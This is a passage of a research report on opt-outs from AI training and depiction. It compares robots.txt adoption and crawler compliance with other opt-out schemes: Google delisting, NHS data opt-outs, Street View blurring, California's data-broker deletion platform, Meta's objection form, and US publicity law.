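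A telephone number is a nearly ideal identifier. A telemarketer has to dial it to reach the person, and software can compare it with 258 million others without confusing two people. Numbers change hands, however, so the list needs upkeep. The FTC's *Report to Congress* (2008) explains that Congress told the agency in 2008 to check the list regularly and remove numbers that no longer belonged there. A face stays with its owner, and a user who uploads a photograph has to supply the face, just as a telemarketer has to supply the number. But face matching is approximate and produces more false matches as the list grows. A face template is also far more sensitive than a telephone number to share with thousands of companies.

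Lawmakers can also copy the legal duty, at least for companies within their reach. Between about 9,400 and 12,100 organisations accessed the do-not-call list each year from 2021 to 2025. Far fewer companies run popular image generators, so a regulator would have fewer to supervise. Telemarketers challenged the do-not-call list as a restriction on free speech and lost on appeal, because the court found that it "targets speech that invades the privacy of the home". A similar duty for image generators might be harder to defend in an American court, because a satirical picture of a senator, for example, does not intrude on anyone's home as a sales call does.

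Enforcement would also need to rely less on complaints. The FTC learns of violations mainly from people who report unwanted calls, but a teacher may never see the fakes that her pupils share. A regulator could instead send image generators test requests with photographs of volunteers on the registry, and fine the companies that produced the pictures.

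## Robots.txt: who used it and which crawlers obeyed

Website owners could refuse automated visitors long before anyone trained an image generator. A crawler is a program that downloads web pages in bulk, traditionally for a search engine and now often for AI training. To keep crawlers out, the owner puts a plain text file named robots.txt at the top level of the site, where a well-behaved crawler looks before it fetches anything else. Three lines are enough:

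```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

The first two lines name GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many AI developers use for training. The slash means every page on the site. If the file contains only these lines, every other crawler is allowed to collect any page, so the default is opt-out and the owner has to keep track of the names of new crawlers.

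Robots.txt began as a voluntary convention, unlike the do-not-call list, which was backed by fines. *Explaining robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) traces it to 1994, when the programmer Martijn Koster proposed the file because crawlers were overloading servers with requests. The original text described the arrangement as "not enforced by anybody". The formal standard, *RFC 9309* (RFC Editor), still only requests that crawlers honour the rules and states that they "are not a form of access authorization".

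Only whoever runs a site can set its robots.txt rules. A school can use them to keep GPTBot away from its staff page, but a teacher pictured there can only ask the school to do so.

### Refusals by large websites

Website owners could not name OpenAI's training crawler in robots.txt until August 2023, when the company published its name, GPTBot. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,455 sites that stayed among the 100,000 most popular from October 2022 to October 2024. They read old copies of each site's robots.txt file and counted the sites that named at least one AI crawler and told it to stay off the whole site. After an initial surge, 12 to 14 per cent of the very largest sites did this, compared with 8 to 10 per cent of the rest. The largest sites also did it sooner.

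The largest sites were only about 1.4 times as likely to refuse. But every site in the sample was popular and probably had someone on staff who could edit robots.txt, so the comparison leaves out the people with the fewest resources.

Later counts used different lists of sites and different counting methods, so they do not form a trend. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found that almost 21 per cent of the top 1,000 sites had rules for GPTBot in July 2025, and that rules for AI crawlers were more common on more popular sites. In AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026), 16.8 per cent of the 6,368 readable robots.txt files among the top 10,000 sites blocked GPTBot. AnswerIndex first published 25.2 per cent because it had counted sites that refused to show their file as blocking all crawlers. According to Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026*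 (2026), 12.7 per cent of top sites blocked AI crawlers by name and another 27.2 per cent blocked all bots with a general rule. Liu and colleagues found such general rules on fewer than 2 per cent of their sites, so the two studies probably used different definitions of a block.

Large publishers can also use a block on crawlers to bargain with AI companies. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 of the sites that Liu and colleagues followed removed their restrictions on GPTBot. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, including Condé Nast, which owns Vanity Fair. An actor photographed for Vanity Fair had no say in the magazine's decisions to block GPTBot and later remove the block.

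### What artists knew and did

Working artists are a better guide to how an ordinary person fares. They have a strong reason to refuse AI training, but few have technical staff. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 of them and found that more than 97 per cent wanted a way to block AI crawlers from their sites, yet 59 per cent had never heard of robots.txt.

Of the artists who had heard of robots.txt, 38 also had a personal website, and 27 of those had not used it. The most common reason they gave was that they did not know how, and nine said they had no control over the file. Only 11 people, about 5 per cent of everyone in the survey, had used robots.txt on their own sites. In the coverage formula, awareness, ability and enrolment therefore excluded about 95 per cent of a highly motivated group, regardless of whether crawlers obeyed the file.

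Liu and colleagues recruited artists through social circles and professional networks, such as private Discord groups, and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample was not random. More than half lived in North America. Artists reached this way probably worry about AI more than others do, which would inflate the 97 per cent. They are probably also better informed, so awareness among artists in general may be even lower than the survey suggests.

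Although few of the artists had used robots.txt, 83 per cent had done something to protect their work. Of those, 71 per cent used Glaze, a program that makes small changes to a picture to disrupt a model's attempts to copy the artist's style. That is about 120 people, compared with the 11 who had used robots.txt. Others posted less, uploaded smaller pictures or moved from Instagram to Cara, a site that promises better protection from AI. Shawn Shan and Ben Zhao, who both worked on the study, helped create Glaze, so their contacts may have been unusually likely to use it. Even so, the numbers are evidence that people without agents and lawyers also protect themselves. Artists shared a tool that they could use without anyone's permission, whereas many could not edit their site's robots.txt file.

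### Carbonmade and Squarespace

Liu and colleagues could compare defaults because the companies that host artists' websites had set different ones. They found 1,182 personal sites through the member lists of two American artists' associations and checked each site's host and robots.txt file.

| Host | What artists could do about AI crawlers in robots.txt | Sites that disallowed any AI crawler |
|---|---|---|
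| Carbonmade | Nothing, but the host disallowed two by default | 100% |
| Squarespace | Press one button to disallow ten | 17% |
| Wix (paid) | Edit the file themselves | 0% |
| Adobe Portfolio, Weebly | Nothing; they could turn away search engines only | 0% |
| ArtStation, Shopify, Wix (free) | Nothing | 0% |

On Squarespace, 49 of 293 artists (17 per cent) had used the button to disallow AI crawlers. Among artists who learned about robots.txt from the survey, 75 per cent said they would be likely to use it. The survey covered different artists, and saying yes in a survey takes little effort, but the gap is too large for politeness alone to explain. It fits the default effect found with pensions and organ donation.

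The 100 per cent figure for Carbonmade is weaker evidence about defaults than it looks, because artists could not change the site's robots.txt file. The figure reflects what a host can impose and does not show how many artists would have kept a block they were free to remove. It also covers only about 20 artists, who had chosen Carbonmade themselves. Carbonmade's block was narrower than Squarespace's, covering only GPTBot and CCBot.

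Paid Wix accounts gave artists the most control over robots.txt, but nobody in the sample had used that control. Liu and colleagues found the interface confusing when they tried to edit the file through their own account. Squarespace made the choice easy, but it told artists that their site "won't be scanned to train AI models", although the button only adds requests to robots.txt.

Some hosts with zeros in the table protected artists in other ways. ArtStation and Carbonmade put a test in front of all automated visitors, and Weebly blocked two AI crawlers at its servers. These measures protected artists who may never have known about them. A company that builds websites for schools could protect thousands of staff portraits in the same way, but only from crawlers.

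### Which crawlers obeyed

To test whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt, Liu and colleagues built two small websites whose robots.txt files disallowed them, and recorded every visit from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited without the researchers prompting them. Seven obeyed, including the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. ByteDance's crawler, Bytespider, read the file and fetched the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT about it, visited once without reading the file.

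Liu and colleagues also asked AI assistants to fetch the forbidden pages. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products read robots.txt and stopped. Apps that outside developers had made for ChatGPT relied on 23 other crawlers. Only one of these fetched the file correctly and obeyed it, and 20 never checked it. A site owner could hardly have named these crawlers in the file in advance, since most people would never have heard of them.

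Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran a stricter test on a busy website at Duke University. They changed the site's robots.txt every two weeks, first asking bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, then restricting most of them to one part of the site, and finally banning them from every page. Average compliance fell from 62 per cent to 31 and then 26 per cent. The first figure overstates obedience, because many bots already waited that long. Under the total ban, compliance was 77 per cent for crawlers that gather AI training data, 35 per cent for AI search crawlers and 1 per cent for headless browsers, which scripts run without a screen and scrapers often use.

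The two studies mostly agree about the best-known crawlers. For the total ban, Kim and colleagues measured compliance as the share of a bot's requests that were for robots.txt, the only file it was still allowed to read.

| Crawler | Main purpose | Liu and colleagues | Kim and colleagues, total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Training | Obeyed | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Training | Obeyed | 100% |
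| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Training | Disobeyed | 3% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | AI search | Obeyed | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | AI search | Obeyed | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | AI search | Did not visit | 20% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Fetching pages for users | Obeyed when asked to fetch a page | 100% |

The results for Applebot conflict, and neither study explains why. Impostors could account for some violations, because any crawler can give a false name. Kim and colleagues found signs of this for 18 bots, but the suspicious visits were too few to explain most of the violations. Also, 15 of the 47 bots that visited while the ban was in force did not open the robots.txt file, so they did not detect the ban.

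Traffic reports from 2025 and 2026 suggest that crawlers have since become less obedient. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, reported in *State of the AI Bots* (2025) that 13.26 per cent of AI bots' requests disobeyed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier level. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* put the figure at 30 per cent by the last quarter of that year, and at 42 per cent for ChatGPT-User.

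PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports TollBit's finding that about 15 per cent of the page fetchers it identified on European sites in the first half of 2026 had reached forbidden pages. This figure counts a different thing in a different place from the earlier 30 per cent, so it does not show an improvement. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them.

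TollBit has a commercial interest in showing that crawlers ignore robots.txt, and it counts every request for a forbidden page as a violation, whether or not the operator promised to obey the file. Known Agents, which sells a service that writes robots.txt files, has the opposite interest. Its *Agentic Web Index* reports 98.5 per cent compliance across more than 5,000 websites, but that figure covers all kinds of bots. Crawlers for search engines and search-ranking tools make up more than 40 per cent of the bot visits it records, so the average could stay high even if AI assistants often ignored the file.

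Much of the disagreement is about what the operators promised. OpenAI tells site owners they can disallow GPTBot to signal that it should not train on their content. But it warns that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a person asked for the page. According to PPC Land, OpenAI removed its earlier commitment for ChatGPT-User in December 2025. Perplexity and Google take a similar view of their own user-triggered fetchers, while Anthropic says all three of its bots obey the file. The two academic studies found good compliance by ChatGPT-User, but those results predate OpenAI's change and may no longer hold.

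This distinction matters for depiction if the web search mode in OpenAI's image generator fetches photographs of named people, which remains unclear. A request to picture the teacher might then send a fetcher to the school's staff page, and the fetcher might ignore the school's robots.txt because a user had started the search. The large developers' training crawlers, which mostly obey robots.txt, would not be involved.

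### Blocking crawlers at the server

Site owners who do not trust crawlers to obey robots.txt can set their servers to recognise a crawler, usually by its name or network address, and return an error instead of the page. Liu and colleagues estimated that 1,433 of the top 10,000 sites, about 14 per cent, blocked two of Anthropic's crawlers this way in October 2024. Only 35 of those sites also named the crawlers in robots.txt, so counts based on the file alone miss many refusals.

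Many smaller sites rely on Cloudflare, which handles traffic between visitors and more than 20 per cent of web domains. Cloudflare offered a single setting to block AI bots, but only 107 (5.7 per cent) of the 1,875 popular sites that Liu and colleagues could check had turned it on. That share was even lower than on Squarespace, although these sites were successful and had people to run them.

Cloudflare has since changed its default for new customers' pages that carry advertising. Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* announced that from 15 September 2026 the company would block training crawlers and user-triggered agents on those pages unless the customer chose otherwise. Cloudflare reasoned that advertisements are a sign the owner wants human visitors. A school's staff page or an artist's portfolio rarely has advertisements, so the new default would mostly protect commercial publishers.

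If the same crawler serves both a search engine and AI training, an owner who blocks it risks disappearing from search results. Lee and Becker say this trade-off is hardest on small sites, because few people can find them anyway. According to PPC Land, researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks. A company can also get around a block by disguising its crawler. *terms.txt* (2026) recounts that in August 2025 Cloudflare documented Perplexity using undeclared crawlers and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its named crawler.

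### Opt-outs from training for artworks

Robots.txt applies to a site, but artists often want to opt a particular picture out of AI training wherever it appears. Spawning, a start-up founded by artists and technologists, built a registry for this. Its website, Have I Been Trained?, let people search a large public collection of image links that had been used to train Stable Diffusion and mark pictures they wanted left out. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, agreed to honour those requests in a later model, but other developers had no obligation to.

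Spawning also proposed ai.txt, a file that a developer's software is meant to read when it downloads a picture for training, whereas a crawler reads robots.txt when it visits a site. If a collection contains only links, an owner can therefore still refuse after someone has listed the picture. Spawning argued that ai.txt had legal force under EU copyright law, but Liu and colleagues thought it unclear how its enforcement would differ from that of robots.txt. The art site DeviantArt proposed a third signal, a "noai" tag inside the web page, which only 17 of the top 10,000 sites were using in October 2024.

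In May 2024 OpenAI announced a more ambitious tool, Media Manager, which would let creators and content owners identify their works and say whether OpenAI could train on them. OpenAI planned to have it ready by 2025, according to Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works*. The tool was supposed to recognise copyrighted text, images, audio and video across many sources, so artists would not have had to find every copy themselves.

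OpenAI missed the deadline and does not seem to have released Media Manager since. It had already stopped mentioning the tool by then, as PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) noted. A former employee told TechCrunch that the tool had not been a priority (quoted in Tsai, *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool*, 2025). Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for AI companies to license their training data, had objected to the idea itself, predicting that "Most creators will never even hear about it, let alone use it". The survey of artists supports the first half of his prediction, since most respondents had not heard of robots.txt, a much older and simpler tool.

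In the European Union, ignoring a valid refusal can infringe copyright. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. The default is therefore opt-out. For works online, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of an appropriate way to reserve the use. Article 3 allows research organisations to mine works for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out.

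The EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. A draft code of practice under the Act would have required signatories to follow robots.txt. Liu and colleagues saw a second rise in restrictions on AI crawlers after August 2024, around the time the Act appeared, though the timing alone does not prove that the Act caused it. If regulators enforce the requirement, it will mainly affect companies that now ignore robots.txt.

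### A photograph on someone else's site

All these tools let whoever controls a website or owns the copyright in a picture refuse, and the person in the picture is often neither. The school controls the page with the teacher's portrait, and the photographer usually owns the copyright unless a contract or local law gives it to the school. The teacher could not reserve rights in the picture under Article 4 or edit the school's robots.txt file. If a local newspaper printed the same portrait, it would have its own robots.txt file and its own reasons for wanting AI search engines to visit.

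Even if the school agreed to help and every crawler obeyed its robots.txt file, the pupil could still save the portrait from the staff page and upload it to an image generator. Robots.txt does not apply to a person using a browser, and opting out of training does not affect uploads.

An actor has more to gain from keeping his pictures out of training, but he controls very few of them. Suppose 5,000 photographs of him are spread evenly across popular websites, and 17 per cent of those sites block a training crawler, about the share that AnswerIndex found for GPTBot. The crawler could still collect about 4,150 photographs, nearly eight times the highest number that Verma and colleagues estimated Stable Diffusion needed to imitate a celebrity. Those estimates came from old models, but with a margin that large, he would find it hard to keep enough photographs out by asking websites one at a time.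 His agent could press some publishers to block the crawler, but they have little reason to agree if an AI company is offering to pay for their archives.

Fame therefore gives people little advantage in using these opt-outs. Large publishers and hosting companies are best placed to use them, and they can either protect the people in their pictures or license the pictures without asking them. People who want to refuse for themselves need a right over their own face or personal data that applies no matter who took the photograph.

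## Who files privacy and data opt-outs

European data protection law lets people object to some uses of information about themselves, no matter who published it. California gives people similar rights against companies that trade in personal data. Several schemes built on these rights have published counts of their users. None of these schemes deals with AI depictions, but in each one an organisation uses people's data until they object. The counts therefore help show whether those who object are mostly ordinary people, like the teacher, or well-known people with good advisers.

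### Delisting from Google's search results

In May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people can ask a search engine to stop showing certain pages in searches for their name, though the pages stay online. This right, known as the right to be forgotten, covers information that is inaccurate, irrelevant or excessive, unless the public's interest in it outweighs the person's privacy.

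A person who wants Google to delist a page fills in an online form with the page's exact address, the searches that lead to it and a comment on how it relates to them. They must also upload a document proving their identity, which need not be a government ID. Google's reviewers decide each request by hand. Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues (2019), in *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*, counted 502,648 requesters up to May 2019, who asked Google to delist 3.2 million pages. Roughly 520 million people lived in the countries covered, so about one in a thousand had used the form. Most of the others probably had nothing they wanted to remove, and the rate among people with a reason to ask is unknown.

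From January 2016 the reviewers also recorded what kind of person was asking.

| Requester | Share of pages requested | Share of those pages delisted |
|---|---|---|
| Private individual | 84.3% | 46.5% |
| Minor | 5.6% | 77.2% |
| Public figure outside government | 4.0% | 37.7% |
| Politician or government official | 3.5% | 13.2% |
| Company | 2.2% | 0% |
| Someone acting for a dead person | 0.4% | 24.3% |

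Requests from famous people were less likely to succeed, because the public has more interest in what a politician did than in what a teacher did. But the study labelled anyone who fitted no other category a "private individual", so that group includes a rich businessman with a team of lawyers. The study doesn't break down requests by income or education, and its authors all worked at Google, which made the classifications.

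Professional help seems to have mattered. The thousand most frequent requesters, mostly law firms and reputation management agencies, were 0.2 per cent of the total but submitted 16.3 per cent of the pages and obtained 23.4 per cent of the delistings. These figures imply that Google delisted about 64 per cent of the pages they submitted, compared with about 41 per cent for everyone else. Professionals may have taken on stronger cases, but they probably also made fewer mistakes. Google rejected about a quarter of requests because of an error by the requester, such as an incomplete address.

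Although some people made requests frequently, about three-quarters of requesters asked for five pages or fewer, and more than a third asked for only one.

### Share of users and rate of use

The 84 per cent is a share of the pages named in requests, so it does not measure how likely an ordinary person is to use the right to be forgotten. A hypothetical country of about a million people illustrates the difference.

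| Group | People | Users of the scheme | Share of all users | Rate of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures | 1,000 | 100 | 5% | 10% |
| Well-off private persons | 200,000 | 1,200 | 57% | 0.6% |
| Other private persons | 800,000 | 800 | 38% | 0.1% |

Private persons make up 95 per cent of the scheme's users, but 99.8 per cent of private persons have not used it. Public figures are 50 times as likely as private persons to use it. The private persons who use it are also unrepresentative, because the well-off are six times as likely as the rest to do so.

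There is probably a similar gap in Google's real data. Public figures outside government accounted for 4 per cent of the pages requested. If fewer than one European in 25 is such a public figure, they requested more pages per head than average. If the proportion is one in a thousand, they requested about 40 times the average. Some of that gap reflects need, since far more people write about an actor than about a teacher.

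### England's health records

England's National Health Service (NHS) allows researchers and planners to use confidential patient records unless the patient objects. The current opt-out began in May 2018, and patients can now object through the NHS app, on a website, or by phone, email or post. By November 2024, 3,619,104 people had objected, or 5.40 per cent of those registered with a family doctor, according to the NHS's *National Data Opt-Out*.

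Almost half of the people who opted out of sharing their NHS data did so within a few months in 2021. That May, the government announced a plan to collect family doctors' records in one central database, and campaigners urged patients to opt out before a deadline in June. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) found that 1.34 million people opted out in one month, raising the rate from 2.77 to 4.97 per cent.

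Objections have continued since then at a much slower pace. A government minister reported about 60,000 more opt-outs over four months in 2026, which he attributed to media interest in Palantir, the American company that supplies the NHS's new data platform. The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (2026) puts this at about 0.1 per cent of the population. Stanciuc's *Palantir NHS data platform* (2026) reports that 44,000 people had filed legal objections to the platform itself by the end of September. Some of them may also have opted out.

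Patients' opt-out rates varied by sex, age and area. At the end of June 2021, 5.53 per cent of women had opted out, compared with 4.41 per cent of men. The rate was highest among people in their thirties, at 6.37 per cent, and lowest among children under ten, at 1.38 per cent. It ranged from 2.31 per cent in Doncaster to 11.35 per cent in Oldham, both northern towns that are poorer than average.

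The evidence is mixed on whether opt-out rates are higher in prosperous areas, as would be expected if opt-outs mainly attracted the well-off. Tazare and colleagues compared about 6,570 medical practices by the deprivation of their neighbourhood and found no clear trend. Earlier, Piel, Parkes and colleagues (2018), in *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data*, reported lower rates in the most deprived areas in December 2017. With thousands of practices, however, even a small difference can be statistically significant, and the rush of opt-outs in 2021 may have brought in different people. Piel and colleagues also cite figures for hospital outpatients, in which 4.61 per cent of Black patients had opted out, compared with 2.87 per cent of white and 1.91 per cent of Asian patients. Wealth is unlikely to explain that order. Distrust of how the state uses medical records seems more plausible,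 though the figures do not include people's reasons.

This is some of the best evidence against the claim that opt-outs mostly serve the powerful, but it has a serious weakness. Both studies assigned deprivation by the practice's postcode, and the patients who opt out at a practice on a poor street may be its richer ones. The published data on the national opt-out include patients' age, sex and area but not their income or education.

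The English pattern also differs from the pattern under opt-in, where people have to agree instead of object. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies of consent to the use of health records in research. Under opt-in procedures, the people who agreed tended to have more education and higher incomes. Having to fill in a form does not seem to select the well-off by itself, and much seems to depend on who cares about the subject.

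### What English patients knew and believed

Many patients do not know that they can opt out. In the survey *Perceptions of anonymised data use and awareness of the NHS data opt-out*, 31.8 per cent of all respondents knew, compared with 53 per cent of NHS staff and only 16.7 per cent of members of the public. Women were more likely to know than men, which may help explain why more of them opted out. The respondents were a mixture of patients, carers, visitors, staff and others, so the overall figure does not represent the population of England.

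As a rough estimate, if 31.8 per cent of people know about the opt-out and 5.4 per cent have used it, about one in six of those who know have opted out. Using the awareness figure for members of the public, the share is closer to one in three. In the coverage formula, low awareness and low enrolment among those who know about the opt-out both reduce the total.

Some people also think they have opted out when they have not. *Opt out rates over time* (2026), a note by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, cites polls in which about 20 per cent of people believed they had opted out, almost four times the true rate. When pollsters described the current rules neutrally, nearly half said they would opt out. That share may be too high, since telling a pollster takes no effort and medConfidential wants stronger opt-outs. But even if only half of those people meant it, there would be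 several times as many patients in the data against their wishes as patients who have opted out.

Because of these mistaken beliefs, surveys are a poor way to find out who has opted out. In Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, 83 per cent of people who said they had opted out used the NHS app, compared with an average of 74 per cent. That suggests they are engaged with the health service and comfortable with technology. But women in the survey reported opting out less than men, while the official count shows women opting out more, which means many respondents must have been wrong about their own status.

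### Homes on Google Street View

Before Google launched Street View in Germany in 2010, it let residents of the 20 largest cities ask it to blur their homes. They could send requests by letter starting in April 2009, and through an online tool in the last few months before the launch. Owners and tenants had the same right, and Google generally did not ask them to prove that they lived there, according to the data protection authority of Lower Saxony, LfD Niedersachsen.

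Google received opt-out requests for Street View in Germany from 244,237 of 8,458,084 households, or 2.89 per cent, and two in three came through the online tool, according to a company blog post quoted by Softpedia (2010). That rate is low after a long national argument about the service, but Google still took on 200 extra people to handle the objections, as Deutsche Welle's *Street View in Germany* (2010) reported. The count covers households rather than individuals and has no breakdown by income, age or education, so it cannot show whether villa owners objected more often than tenants in flats.

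An objection does not last forever. Google and Apple periodically replace their street pictures, and Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg's *Keine Fotos bei Google Street View und Apple Look Around*, a guide from a consumer advice centre, recommends repeating the objection when that happens. Someone who objected in 2010 and never did so again could find their house visible.

Google blurs faces automatically, and people can ask it to blur the rest of their body too. HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, the annual report of Hamburg's data protection commissioner, describes a complaint from someone photographed near their workplace, who thought they were still recognisable with their face blurred. The service protects nearly every face by default, while fewer than 3% of households obtained protection for their home by asking.

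### California's deletion platform

Data brokers collect and sell information about people who did not give it to them directly. Californians could already tell these companies to stop selling their data, but they had to contact each one separately, and the state had more than 500 registered brokers, according to the California State Senate's *How Californians can use a new state website*. At five minutes a request, contacting them all would have taken more than 40 hours.

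The state's Delete Act replaced this with a single request. Since 1 January 2026, residents have been able to create a profile on the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), verify that they live in California, and ask all registered brokers at once to delete their information, as JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live* explains. The brokers had to start complying on 1 August.

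Four announcements show the pace of sign-ups, with totals for January (InMenlo's *DROP privacy law is proving popular with Californians*, 2026), February (PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks*), June (CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds*, 2026) and August (MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers*, 2026).

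| Date in 2026 | Total | New sign-ups a day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 155,000 | about 7,800 |
| 27 February | 242,000 | about 2,300 |
| 2 June | more than 300,000 | about 600 |
| 25 August | more than 500,000 | about 2,400 |

The daily figures are approximate, partly because the January total counts requests and later totals count people. They show a rush at the launch, a quiet spring and a second rush in the summer, when brokers' duty to delete data took effect.

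The February total was already far above the agency's forecasts, but half a million people is only about 1.3 per cent of California's 39 million residents. The totals don't show whether those people are richer or better educated than the rest. There is also no count of people who wrote to brokers one by one, so nobody can say how many more people opted out because of the single form.

The single form clearly increased the number of requests each sign-up sends. With about 580 brokers on the list, 500,000 people can send about 290 million requests. A teacher who spends a few minutes on the platform sends as many as an actor whose lawyer does it for him. Under the old system, the actor had an advantage because he could pay someone to write the 500 letters.

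### Meta's objection form

Meta began training its AI on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adults in the European Union on 27 May 2025. It did not ask for consent, and argued that its legitimate interest in the data was enough under EU law. Users had to object by 26 May to keep out everything they had already posted. *Missed the meta AI deadline?*, an advice page from the German university RPTU, explains that a later objection covers only new posts, and that Facebook and Instagram have separate forms.

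The 2024 version of the procedure was harder to use. Heise online's *AI training with user data* reports complaints by the privacy group noyb that users had to log in to see the form and give personal reasons for objecting. Someone without an account could not open that form, even if her school had posted pictures of her. When Meta resumed its plans in 2025, it promised to notify users in the app and by email with a link to the form, according to Decision Marketing's *Only 7% of Meta users agree with AI data grab policy*.

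Meta does not appear to have published how many people objected, so the evidence is limited to what users knew and wanted. noyb (2025) commissioned a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, in which almost 75 per cent had heard of Meta's AI training plans and only 7 per cent wanted their data used for training. Decision Marketing reports that almost two-thirds had heard of the plans. The survey took place in June, according to PPC Land's *Only 7% want Meta to use their data for AI, finds survey*, after the deadline for objecting to the use of older posts had passed.

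By noyb's own figures, at least 68 per cent of users had heard of the plans and did not actively want to take part. Some were surely indifferent rather than opposed, and noyb, which has filed complaints against Meta across Europe, had an interest in the result. Users could also have heard of the plans without knowing about the form. But a count of objections would be unusually informative, because with awareness this high, a low count would have to come mostly from difficulty, indifference or people not knowing how to refuse.

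### Publicity, forms and proof of identity

| Scheme | Users counted | Share of those eligible | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google delisting | 502,648 requesters in five years | about 0.1% | Give exact addresses and prove identity |
| English health records | 3.6 million people | 5.4% | Use an app or website, phone or write |
| German Street View, 2010 | 244,237 requests | 2.9% of households | Write or use an online tool, without proof |
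| Californian data brokers | more than 500,000 people | about 1.3% | Create one profile and prove residence |
| Meta's AI training | unknown | unknown | Fill in a form for each service |

The percentages in the table reveal little about why people object, because the schemes differ in too many ways. Changes within a single scheme are more informative, and they point most strongly to publicity. In England, the form hardly changed in June 2021, but news of the planned database and a deadline led 1.34 million people to opt out. California had two rushes of opt-outs, and 35 per cent of the people who used Google's delisting form in its first five years first used it in the first year. People learned from the news about a threat as well as a form, so these surges don't show whether they acted because they now knew they could object or because they were worried.

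Publicity also steers people to whichever form it mentions. English patients have a second opt-out, which stops their family doctor's practice from sharing their records. This opt-out directly affected the data in the 2021 plan, but it needed a separate paper form, and medConfidential says the NHS did not point people to it. medConfidential estimates that the rate for this opt-out rose by only about a quarter, to 3.3 per cent, while the national opt-out more than doubled. The gap may be larger, because medConfidential's starting figure for the second opt-out dates from 2016, and Piel and colleagues show that the rate had already reached 3.07 per cent by the end of 2017. Many people who wanted to keep their records out of the database therefore probably filled in the wrong form or only one of the two.

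Depiction registries would face the same problem if several competed, or if people mistook refusing AI training for refusing depiction. A teacher who objected to AI training on Meta's form might reasonably believe she had also stopped people from making fakes of her with Meta's tools. Putting every opt-out on one form would prevent that mistake but, as California shows, would not by itself persuade most people to sign up.

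The effect of identity checks is the hardest to judge. Neither Street View's opt-out nor the do-not-call registry required proof of identity. Fewer than 3 per cent of households used the Street View opt-out, while most American adults said they joined the registry, which offered relief from calls they were already getting. Requiring proof of identity seems to matter less than whether people feel the harm, at least when the proof is easy to supply.

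A change to Google Street View may soon provide a better test. Since 28 July 2026, Google has required proof of address before it blurs a German home, to prevent false or mistaken requests, since the blurring cannot be undone. An electricity bill is enough, with everything but the address and date blacked out, according to *Neuerungen bei Google Street View* (2026), a notice from Saxony-Anhalt's data protection commissioner. If Google published monthly request counts from before and after the change, they would show how many people a light check puts off.

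In December 2017, 24 English general practices had national opt-out rates above 50 per cent, far higher than any publicity campaign has achieved. Some reported rates above 90 per cent, and Piel and colleagues questioned whether every patient there had asked to opt out. medConfidential replies that the NHS wrote to people with an opt-out in 2018 and found no sign that the letters surprised them. It believes that practices with high rates tend to ask new patients directly when they register. If so, a school that asked staff about depiction when taking their portraits could do more for them than a registry could by advertising, provided the registry accepted refusals in bulk.

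## Who can use publicity and digital-replica law

In much of the United States, people have a right of publicity, which lets them control commercial use of their identity, including their face, whoever took the photograph. This right comes mainly from state law. It is formally an opt-in rule, because an advertiser needs permission first. But nobody checks for permission before an advertisement appears, so the person depicted has to find the advertisement, work out who is responsible and go to court.

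The right has two origins, which help explain why states disagree about whom it protects. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, an unknown teenager whose portrait a flour company had printed on about 25,000 advertisements. After a public outcry, the legislature gave every living person in the state a right to sue the next year. Half a century later, in a dispute between chewing-gum companies over pictures of baseball players, a federal court treated a player's picture as an asset he could license and called his interest a right of publicity. Anyone can suffer the injury to dignity that Roberson complained of, but only people whose pictures have market value can lose licensing income.

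### What a claimant has to prove

Under California's judge-made law, a claimant must show that the defendant used their identity without consent, gained some advantage from it and caused an injury. Under a separate statute, section 3344 of the Civil Code, the claimant must prove that the defendant knowingly used their name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on a product or to advertise or sell something. New York's statute requires written consent for uses in advertising and trade.

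Neither state requires a living claimant to be famous, but some other states come close. Pennsylvania, Ohio and Indiana protect only people whose name or likeness has commercial value, which Pennsylvania defines as an interest developed through "the investment of time, effort and money". A teacher in Pittsburgh whose face appeared in an advertisement would have to rely on the older law of privacy, while one in Chicago could use an Illinois statute that covers everyone.

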